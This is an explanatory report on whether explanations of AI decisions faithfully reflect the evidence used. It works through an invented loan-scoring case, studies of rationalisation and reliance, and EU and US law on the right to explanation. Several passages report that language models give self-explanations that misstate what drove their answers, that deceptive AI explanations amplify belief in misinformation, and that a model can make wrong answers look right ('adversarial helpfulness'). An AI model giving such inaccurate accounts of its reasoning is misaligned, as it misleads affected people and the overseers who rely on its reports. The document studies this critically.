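# Explaining AI decisions by the evidence actually used

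## What an explanation of an AI decision is for

Organisations use AI to decide, or to help people decide, who gets a loan, which job applicants reach an interview and what treatment a doctor should recommend. An explanation of such a decision is an account of how it came about. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define an explanation broadly, as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. They make accuracy a separate requirement, so an explanation can meet their definition and still be false. Most of the difficulty lies in making an explanation accurate.

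### Decisions and recommendations

What needs explaining depends on whether the system decides or only advises. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), treats a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what others do or may engage a person's rights. A business that accepts only certain payment cards made its decision in advance, and its payment system only applies the rule. A lettings platform that analyses someone's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, and then allows or blocks a lease, is judging the person, and the ICO counts that as the system's own decision.

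A recommendation, by contrast, is an output that a person meaningfully weighs before anyone acts on it. In the ICO's draft, human involvement is meaningful when someone with suitable training reviews the case while the outcome can still change, considers the data behind it and has the authority to alter the result. It is not enough to make spot checks or to have designed the system. If a clocking-in system flags an employee's lateness and a manager reviews the records before issuing a warning, the manager has made the decision.

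Many organisations that think they receive recommendations may in fact be issuing automated decisions. In March 2026 the ICO published findings from its work with over 30 employers on automated recruitment, according to *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, by the law firm A&O Shearman. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* gives the key finding: many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. If staff approve every recommendation without weighing it, an honest explanation has to account for the system's output, but if a loan officer does weigh it, the explanation also has to cover what the officer did with the recommendation and why.

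### An invented loan application

Take an invented lender that scores each applicant with one formula:

score = 40 + 0.4 × income (in thousand euros) − 0.5 × debt ratio (in per cent) + 2 × years in current job − 12 if the applicant's postcode is on a list of high-loss areas

The lender approves a score of 45 or more. The invented applicant earns 40 thousand euros, has a debt ratio of 30 per cent, has spent two years in the job and lives in a listed postcode.

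| Item | Points | Running score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting score | 40 | 40 |
| Income: 0.4 × 40 | +16 | 56 |
| Debt ratio: 0.5 × 30 | −15 | 41 |
| Years in job: 2 × 2 | +4 | 45 |
| Listed postcode | −12 | 33 |

The applicant scores 33, which is 12 short of the 45 needed, and the lender refuses the loan. The score and the refusal are separate things. In *What is ADM*, the ICO likewise treats a risk score as profiling, and setting someone's premium by that score with no meaningful human involvement as an automated decision. Before the postcode deduction the applicant had exactly 45, so the same person at an unlisted address would get the loan. An income of 70 thousand euros would also have closed the gap, so naming the postcode as the single reason depends on choosing what to compare the case with.

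### Three things people call an explanation

An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" could be asking any of three questions. The first is how the system works in general, which is explained by the formula and the threshold that apply to everybody. The second is why this case came out as it did, which the table above explains. The third is whether the refusal is justified, when it took 12 points from someone because other people in the area failed to repay. Arithmetic can't settle that question. Answering it takes evidence on whether the list predicts losses, and a view about whether a lender may use it even if it does.

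An explanation can be accurate even when the decision is wrong. Suppose the lender put the postcode on its list by mistake. The refusal is then wrong, but the statement "the postcode deduction took you below 45" is still accurate. Phillips and colleagues therefore separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model can likewise answer wrongly and still give an accurate account of what led to the answer.

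A good justification seems to be enough when the person can check the argument and is free to ignore the advice. A patient choosing a treatment wants to know whether it suits them, and a good argument that it does is useful however the machine reached its recommendation. A justification is much less useful to someone who has been refused. A lender can nearly always make a respectable case for turning down someone with a modest income and some debt, and an applicant who hears only that case would not learn that a postcode list made the difference.

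### Faithful and plausible

A faithful explanation accurately reports what the system used and what influenced its decision. A plausible explanation convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. This sharp distinction comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about software that processes language. They did not coin the words, but they complained that researchers kept confusing the two properties and argued that each needs its own evaluation.

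An explanation can have either property without the other. If the invented lender's letter gives gaps in the applicant's credit history as the reason, most readers will find it plausible, but it is unfaithful because the formula has no term for credit history. A reason like this, offered for a decision it did not help to produce, is a rationalisation. If the letter instead cites the postcode list and the 12 points, it is faithful, but an applicant who has never missed a payment may find it too absurd to believe.

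*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as separate from the other two properties. A thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg shows why, using a system that highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer. The system highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings should not be used to judge faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. That leaves comparing the explanation with the system's behaviour, for instance by changing an input and watching the output.

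They also doubt that perfect faithfulness exists outside very simple systems. An explanation simplifies, so it loses something, and they would rather ask how faithful it is for a given task or case. How to measure even that is unsettled. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The paper traces this to choices that the general definition leaves open, such as which changed inputs to compare with the original.

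### Leaving out and making up

An unfaithful explanation is incomplete if it omits a factor that mattered, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not matter or misdescribes what a factor did. A factor is any item of input that could affect the decision. The terms come from logic by way of *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), which describes soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth".

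The credit-history letter is unsound. A letter can also be incomplete. Suppose the invented lender writes only that the debt ratio took 15 points off the applicant's score. That was the largest deduction, but the letter leaves out the postcode, without which the lender would have approved the loan. The applicant has no way to notice the omission, because everything in the letter is true.

Making an explanation more complete also makes it longer. Kulesza and colleagues tested this trade-off on 17 people, who received song recommendations with explanations of varying soundness and completeness. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people, but participants who got them achieved three of the four best scores for understanding the system. Participants found very unsound explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. The study was small and its stakes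 were low, so its finding that completeness matters more than soundness may not apply to a refusal letter. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that the same researchers later drew more cautious advice from this work, that explanations should be sound and complete but not overwhelming.

### Rules, scoring models and language models

That standard is much harder to meet for some systems than for others. Written rules are the easiest to explain, because a reader can follow a case through each condition. The rule "Refuse anyone under 18" explains why a 17-year-old was refused, provided that the software actually applies it.

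A trained scoring model learns its weights from past cases, and how easily anyone can explain it depends on its size and on how its factors interact. The invented formula is the simplest kind of scoring model. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, gives the example of a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that a lender can trace from income and employment history to the outcome. But the recommender in Kulesza and colleagues' study pooled the votes of 100 such trees, too many for anyone to hold in mind. For models like that, developers turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision. Douglas warns that these only approximate the model's reasoning, and he would restrict fully automated decisions to models that people can read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg are warier of dividing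 models into those people can read and those that need post-hoc explanations, because they think someone still has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable".

A language model, software trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can read an entire file and write a fluent recommendation. It is the hardest of these systems to explain, because nobody can tell from its billions of internal numbers which line of the file affected the recommendation. It will also readily give reasons for its own answer, in what is called a self-explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that these reasons reflect the real process. The model generates them the same way it generated the answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer, and asking for reasons may change the answer.

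*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, reports that self-explanations from every model tested helped other models predict that model's behaviour. For the best performers, they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. In one of the study's dilemmas, though, swapping the pedestrians' genders led a model to swerve, contrary to the explanation it had given. Self-explanations are therefore informative on average, but an applicant receives only one, which may be misleading.

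### Who uses an explanation

The person affected by a decision must be able to check the facts, see what counted against them, and work out whether to reapply or object. The invented applicant therefore needs to know about the postcode list, since otherwise they might think their only option is to spend two more years paying down debt.

A reviewer uses an explanation to decide whether to follow the system in a particular case. Shanklin and colleagues describe a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence; an unfaithful explanation could lead the clinician to rely on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons. Developers use explanations of errors to find and remove a misleading factor that the model has picked up, and a wrong explanation leads them to repair the wrong part. An auditor, perhaps working for a regulator, checks across many decisions whether the stated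 reasons match what the system did. This matters legally in the United States, where lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal.

One explanation will rarely serve all of these people. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist who describes the same finding in full to a colleague and in outline to an undergraduate. Expertise also affects what convinces a reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical terms may impress a lay reader, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. The level of detail can therefore vary with the reader, as long as each version is true of the same decision.

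### What a faithful explanation should disclose

Kulesza and colleagues built their explanations from the system's inputs, an overview of how it decides, the reasons for the particular outcome and the system's certainty. Phillips and colleagues would add the limits of what the system can handle. A way to get mistakes put right is not part of faithfulness in the strict sense, but without one an affected person who finds an error can do nothing about it. For a decision about a person, the items are these:

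- The evidence used, meaning everything the system received about the case and which version of the system processed it. For the invented applicant this is the income, the debt ratio, the years in the job and the postcode's place on the list.
- What moved the decision, including anything a human reviewer contributed. Here the account must include the 12-point deduction that took the score from 45 to 33.
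- How uncertain the outcome is, in terms that someone has checked against what happened in earlier cases.
- What the system did not know, and the kinds of case it cannot handle reliably. The invented formula has no term for savings or repayment record.
- How to get an error corrected, whether it lies in the data, the reasoning or the outcome, and who has the power to change the result.

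## Why a convincing but untrue reason does harm

Suppose the invented lender's refusal letter gives a short time in the job and a high level of debt as its two reasons. Few readers would question them. The lender's average applicant has spent five years in the job and has a debt ratio of 24 per cent, while this applicant has spent two years and has a ratio of 30 per cent, so both descriptions are accurate. The applicant decides to stay in the job longer, reduce the debt and apply again.

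### Years spent on the wrong thing

| Version of the case | Calculation | Score | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As it stood | 40 + 16 − 15 + 4 − 12 | 33 | Refusal |
| Job and debt both at the average | 40 + 16 − 12 + 10 − 12 | 42 | Refusal |
| Only the postcode deduction removed | 40 + 16 − 15 + 4 | 45 | Approval |

Catching up with the average takes three years and adds nine points, which leaves the applicant three points short. With the debt ratio at 24 per cent, the score reaches 45 only after six and a half years in the job, four and a half years after the refusal. Both of the lender's reasons are terms in the formula, so this letter is harder to fault than the one about credit history, but it wrongly suggests that they account for the refusal.

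In the law review article *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) illustrate the same problem with an imaginary law school. The school admits students using a neural network, a model too complex to interpret, based on their undergraduate grades and their score on the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. It then explains each decision with a simpler linear model that roughly copies the network. An applicant with an LSAT score of 175 would conclude from the linear model that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4, so she could raise her average to 3.0 and still be rejected.

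### What the false reason hides

Where people live often correlates with their ethnicity and income, so a postcode list can put one group at a disadvantage without naming it. If every refusal letter cites jobs and debts, neither neighbours who compare letters nor a regulator who reads a thousand of them will find anything odd. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, a reason the judge never uses against white defendants. Each ruling looks acceptable by itself, so the discrimination shows only when someone compares the sentences.

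An untrue reason can also hide a simple mistake. If the lender recorded the wrong postcode but blamed the applicant's job history and debts, the applicant will check the job dates and debt figures, find them correct and give up. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) cites a *Los Angeles Times* story about a Californian named Joseph, whom Bank of America refused a credit card despite his excellent credit score of 820. The bank's letter mentioned another score, produced by a company called SageStream. Joseph asked SageStream how it had calculated the score and got no satisfactory answer, but he at least knew whom to ask.

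A false reason also misdirects the people who maintain the system. Suppose the lender notices that it is turning away reliable borrowers, and its engineers, relying on the letters, double the points for each year in the job from two to four. The invented applicant now scores 37 and is still refused. Someone with ten years in the job gains 20 points, whether or not they are likely to repay, and the engineers haven't changed the list. There is some evidence that explanations mislead professionals too. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them.

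### Reviewers and wrong answers

In their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues studied people reviewing an AI's advice. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering LSAT logic questions. They picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, 84 per cent on the reviews and 65 per cent on the LSAT, so that always agreeing with the AI would give little advantage over working alone. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT.

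The explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people averaged 89 per cent with the AI's confidence figure alone and 88 per cent with its explanation added. But the effect depended on whether the AI was right. An explanation of the AI's answer tended to help when the AI was right, but made people less accurate on beer reviews and the LSAT when it was wrong. On book reviews, people did about 5 per cent better with an explanation when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of them could spot those mistakes unaided.

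The LSAT task comes close to a direct test of rationalisation. The researchers found no automated way to generate reasonable explanations for it, so one of them wrote an argument for every possible answer, with help from a test-preparation book. None of these arguments had influenced the model's answers, but people still did worse when they read one supporting a wrong answer.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in the more fluent prose that language models write, in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to judge, from a short table of facts, whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67 to 76 per cent of the time. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation, and the rest read one in a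 neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

The researchers had registered in advance their prediction that accuracy would fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but the explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People did follow the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The most insistent style did not increase agreement any further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. The extra agreement came in large part from cases where the AI was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. On the other hand, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and a loan officer rarely gets such feedback.

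Explanations helped in a third experiment, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). People working on LSAT questions corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's wrong answers when they read a language model's explanation, against 27.5 per cent when they saw only its prediction. They also accepted 89.2 per cent of its right answers, against 62.5 per cent. Even in the best group, people left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument, which may be why the explanations helped. That can't be the full reason, though, because Bansal and colleagues' participants did worse on the same kind of question. A loan file looks more like the student records in Marusich and colleagues' study, because nothing in it shows whether the applicant will repay.

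People sometimes accept a reason that explains nothing. In 1978 Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of others at a photocopier. With five pages to copy, 60 per cent of people agreed when the person gave no reason, and 93 per cent agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies". A genuine reason, being in a rush, did hardly better at 94 per cent. With 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference. In 2019 Eiband and colleagues tested such placebo explanations in software, in a laboratory study of 30 people who used a prototype that gave nutrition advice. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. The study was too small to settle much, and the photocopier result suggests that people look harder at a reason when agreeing is more inconvenient.

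People don't seem to be won over by an explanation just because it is true, either. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* describes an experiment on credit decisions by Lu and colleagues (2021), in which people were less satisfied with a readable decision tree than with explanations from methods that do not reveal how the model works. Marusich and colleagues tested only explanations given in good faith, and the effect may be stronger when the deception is deliberate. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that such systems can also amplify belief in misinformation. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to research on cases where a language model's explanation makes its wrong answer look right without any intent to deceive. One group of researchers calls this "adversarial helpfulness".

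### People do it too

People give untrue reasons for their own choices, usually in good faith. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described asking passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Virtually everyone denied that position had played a part when the researchers suggested it.

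In choice-blindness experiments, people defend a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down, and some cited details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the rejected photograph.

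These participants were sincere, so someone who heard only their explanations would have had no reason to doubt them. The researchers knew the explanations were untrue because they had arranged the stockings and swapped the photographs themselves.

### Insincere by design

Babic and Cohen argue that post-hoc explanation, by methods such as LIME and SHAP, has this fault built in. Their objection doesn't apply to models simple enough to read, such as the invented formula. Without revealing how the complex model works, a post-hoc method builds a second, simple model that imitates it around the case in question, and gives the terms of that second model as the reasons. The imitation can't match the original everywhere, because a simple model that did could replace it. So two rejected students may receive reasons from two different imitations, and the one used for the first student might have admitted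 the second.

One analogy for a convincing but untrue reason is a clerk whom a prisoner asks why the judge denied parole. The clerk sees that, in the morning's decisions, everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that the missing diploma was the reason. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about it. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, that would have fitted the decisions equally well. Prisoners might study for a diploma that won't help them, and campaigners might attack a rule that doesn't exist. On this view, the clerk would do better to admit that nobody knows why the judge decided as she did, and to add that the decision is defensible on several grounds.

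Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design", a term they apply to the explanations without implying that the software has a personality. The clerk comparison is a little unfair, though, because a clerk can only look at decisions the judge has already made, whereas LIME feeds the complex model altered versions of the case and records the results. Those results are evidence of what affects the model's output, even if the summary of them is rough. An explanation produced after the decision can therefore be faithful. The argument does establish that agreement with the outcome doesn't prove an explanation is faithful, since the method selects its explanation to agree.

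### How far the replies go

One objection to Babic and Cohen is that human decision-makers also rationalise, and institutions accept it. An appeal court reviews the reasons a trial judge wrote down and doesn't normally ask what really moved the judge. Babic and Cohen accept this for people, because it would be unfair to demand reasons that judges may be unable to find in themselves. But a developer can often choose a model whose reasons anyone can read, so the same excuse doesn't apply. This answers the objection for the invented lender, which has its formula to hand, but less decisively for large language models. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think it far from clear that anyone can produce the main factors behind such a model's output. Even so, a developer can run the same case again with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge. A later section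 reports how often models' stated reasons fail that kind of test.

An approximate reason may also be better than none. In the imaginary law school, the straight line and the network treat applicants near the average almost identically, so the line gives most of them sound advice, though it misleads applicants at the extremes. Babic and Cohen also concede that a readable model may be less accurate. In their made-up data, the simple model misplaces nine students out of 150 and the network six. They would tentatively ban opaque models where democratic freedoms or procedural justice are at stake, but not everywhere. How rough an explanation can be seems to depend on whether the person can act on it. A loan applicant who is told "You were 12 points short, and each further year in the job adds two" doesn't learn everything about the decision, but will get the loan after six more years in the job.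 An applicant who is told only that the reasons were job and debt, with no figures, has no such assurance. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who are otherwise keen on the practical uses of self-explanations, hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

The most serious objection is that people want a justification more than a cause. According to Babic and Cohen, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that a bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, even if its model based the decision on something else. Philosophers call the reasons that produced an action motivating reasons, and the reasons that count in its favour normative reasons. Hadfield thinks normative reasons are enough. Babic and Cohen replied in 2023 that people who ask why usually want the motivating reasons. They imagine two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down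 because of thick cloud but tells the follower that the gap had grown too wide. Both would be good reasons to slow down, but a follower who believes the false explanation may fly into the leader the next time there is cloud.

Three years later, writing with Savulescu, they still regard post-hoc explanation as a false promise, but they now argue that people subject to automated decisions, such as the granting of loans, are owed a justification instead. They think a justification has to defend how a system distributes benefits and harms, which takes more than a respectable sentence in a letter, and that people have to do the moral reasoning themselves. In one of their cases, an algorithm places 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health in the queue for a kidney, and they find it hard to see how anyone could defend the result.

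This moves the question from the single refusal to the system, which helps a regulator more than it helps the applicant. But the true reason is still needed. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* also starts from the idea that people care most about whether a decision was fair, and sets out two kinds of evidence for fairness. One is that some change within the person's control would have led to a better result. The other is that changing an irrelevant attribute, such as membership of a group, would have made no difference. Both are claims about how the system behaves, so a lender can't support either with a reason its system didn't use. In the invented case, the second test depends on the postcode, and nobody can apply it until the lender discloses the list.

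## What laws and official guidance require

The invented lender's duty to disclose its postcode list depends on where the applicant lives and whether a person took a real part in the refusal. In the European Union, anyone turned down by a fully automated system can ask how it used their data. In the United States, a lender must give a rejected borrower the principal reasons, whatever technology it used, but no federal law gives people a comparable general right outside credit. State rules in California and Colorado take effect in January 2027. This section describes the rules as of December 2026.

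### The ten-euro phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled the question in February 2025.

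An Austrian phone operator refused to sign or extend a ten-euro-a-month contract with a customer, called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

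According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had sent CK a score showing very good credit standing and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the profiling that led to her being refused a contract had rated her as unable to pay even ten euros a month. The company had apparently explained a different result from the one behind the refusal.

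Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company in October 2019, and the ruling became final. The company disclosed nothing more. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, nevertheless decided that the company had done enough, and CK went to court again. This time the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert, who listed the least that the company should hand over:

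- the personal data about CK behind each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the formula gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, so the company would have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

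### What the judges decided

The CJEU held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Because of the word "actually", a company is legally required to explain how it scored someone, and a plausible account of how it might have done so is not enough. The judges said that if the Vienna court confirms a discrepancy between the score Dun & Bradstreet sent CK and the profiling that lost her the contract, the company must explain it.

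They also limit the form an explanation can take. Sending a complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people could not follow either. The person must be able to tell which of their data the system used. For profiling like CK's, a national court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, which tells the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

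The invented loan shows a weakness in that permission. The lender could truthfully write that an income of 70 thousand euros would have led to approval, but an applicant who read only that would not learn about the postcode list. That statement alone would fall short of the judgment, which also requires the lender to make clear which personal data it used, including the postcode. But the judgment does not require the lender to choose the most useful counterfactual.

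The CJEU ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a general rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

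The Vienna court had asked whether an explanation counts as meaningful only if the person can use it to work out whether it is true. The CJEU answered that the explanation must describe what the company actually did, and that people can check their own data through the ordinary right of access. It did not give them a separate power to test the explanation itself. In practice, that leaves the testing to an authority or a court, which can look at the formula and at other people's scores. The CJEU also left CK's dispute for the national court to decide, as its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), points out.

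### Fully automated decisions and the Uber fine

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It prohibits them unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a loan officer really weighs the score, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the right to an explanation of the logic, which CK used, becomes much less certain.

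In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that the lender draws strongly on. The agency therefore cannot avoid the article by arguing that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. This is why Dun & Bradstreet, and not only the phone operator, owed CK an explanation. A person can ask for an explanation at any time, and the organisation normally has one month to answer.

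Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission published a package of proposals to simplify digital law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the amendments to the AI Act are one part of that package. A separate proposal would amend the GDPR, among other things to let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The regulation that lawmakers adopted in July 2026 did not amend the GDPR, and in November Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) still described Article 22 with its three existing exceptions.

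The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision of 17 August 2026. The fine is not final. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* ranks it as the second-largest under the GDPR. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or poor customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them when poor ratings persisted. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, attributes the violation in *Automated decisions* (2026) to the complete absence of human intervention in decisions that cost drivers their earnings.

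The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. It objected to the missing information and the lack of human involvement, not to false reasons, so the case adds little to the CJEU's ruling on what an explanation must contain. It does show what regulators count as human review. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports the authority's view that a review must be effective and able to change the outcome, and that Uber's reviews did not meet this standard. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and maintains that its policies include human reviews. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, reports that Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and that no court has given a final ruling.

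### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains its own right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

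Article 86 of the AI Act can cover a decision that a loan officer makes on the basis of an AI score, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when no human is involved. Article 86 would therefore fill the largest gap in the GDPR, but it is unclear whether it has taken effect.

On the plain wording of the law, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date for the Annex III uses is 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, and the Omnibus does not amend it. The consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* also keeps 2 August 2026 as the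 date for everything without its own date.

The practical force of Article 86 is doubtful for two reasons. The article that classifies systems as high-risk is among the postponed provisions, so a lender could argue that it doesn't yet have a high-risk system in the legal sense. The Omnibus also rewrote a transitional rule, Article 111(2). Under the new version, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Operators include deployers, so a lender that keeps the same scoring system could claim to owe nothing under Article 86, even after December 2027.

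An applicant could reply that the Annex lists credit scoring by name and that lawmakers, who postponed other parts of the law, chose not to postpone Article 86. A court may have to decide. Meanwhile, the developer's duty to give deployers instructions, including the system's accuracy and known risks, has been postponed to December 2027. A deployer who wants to comply with Article 86 today may therefore lack the information it needs, unless its contract requires the developer to provide it.

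### Newer European rules for loans and platform work

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, gives loan applicants a more certain right to an explanation. Under Article 18(8), the right applies when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether someone can repay. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give the lender their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the refusal.

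The article covers any assessment that involves automated processing, so applicants keep the right even when a loan officer is involved. It places the duty on the lender, which the applicant already knows, rather than on a scoring company they may never have heard of. The lender must tell a rejected applicant about the automated processing and how to contest the result. Because this is a directive, each country has to write the rules into its own law, and the details of an applicant's rights depend on that law.

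The Platform Work Directive of 2024 now covers people in the Uber drivers' position. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. Platforms must tell workers the main parameters their automated systems use and the relative importance of each, and few laws come as close to requiring disclosure of the weights. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks.

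### The Dutch draft on explanations

The Dutch data protection authority, which fined Uber, has made the most detailed attempt to turn the GDPR's wording into instructions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) reports that on 21 April 2026 the authority published draft guidelines on the right to an explanation, with requirements for content, timing and presentation. The draft is 31 pages long, and PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) mentions online car hire and loan assessments among the settings the authority has in mind.

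Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) notes that an organisation would have to give a general explanation of how its system reaches decisions and a personal explanation of how it reached the decision about the person concerned. The invented lender's general explanation would have to describe its scoring method and threshold in plain words. Its personal explanation would have to mention the postcode, the 12 points and the score of 33.

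The draft also separates models by how readable they are, from clear to opaque. The authority does not accept a language model's self-explanation as valid. That position fits the CJEU's test well, because an organisation that merely forwards a self-explanation to an applicant has not established what procedure it actually applied. If the invented lender replaced its formula with a language model and sent applicants whatever reasons the model wrote, it would need separate evidence that those reasons matched the model's behaviour.

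Such a strict rule has drawbacks, since a lender with no better method might write vaguer letters or stop using language models for decisions altogether. The authority would probably accept the second outcome. The notice for a workshop it held in May, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, describes how language models are increasingly built into workplace software and warns that opaque systems pose serious risks to transparency.

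The consultation closed on 26 May 2026, and the authority planned to publish the guidance later that year. Until then, the April text is a strong indication of how one regulator thinks, but not a rule. Even the final version would not be binding like a judgment, though the authority can issue fines. The authority published separate guidelines on meaningful human intervention in July 2025, according to *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) on the government site Digital Government.

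### Principal reasons in American credit law

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. The statement must give the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

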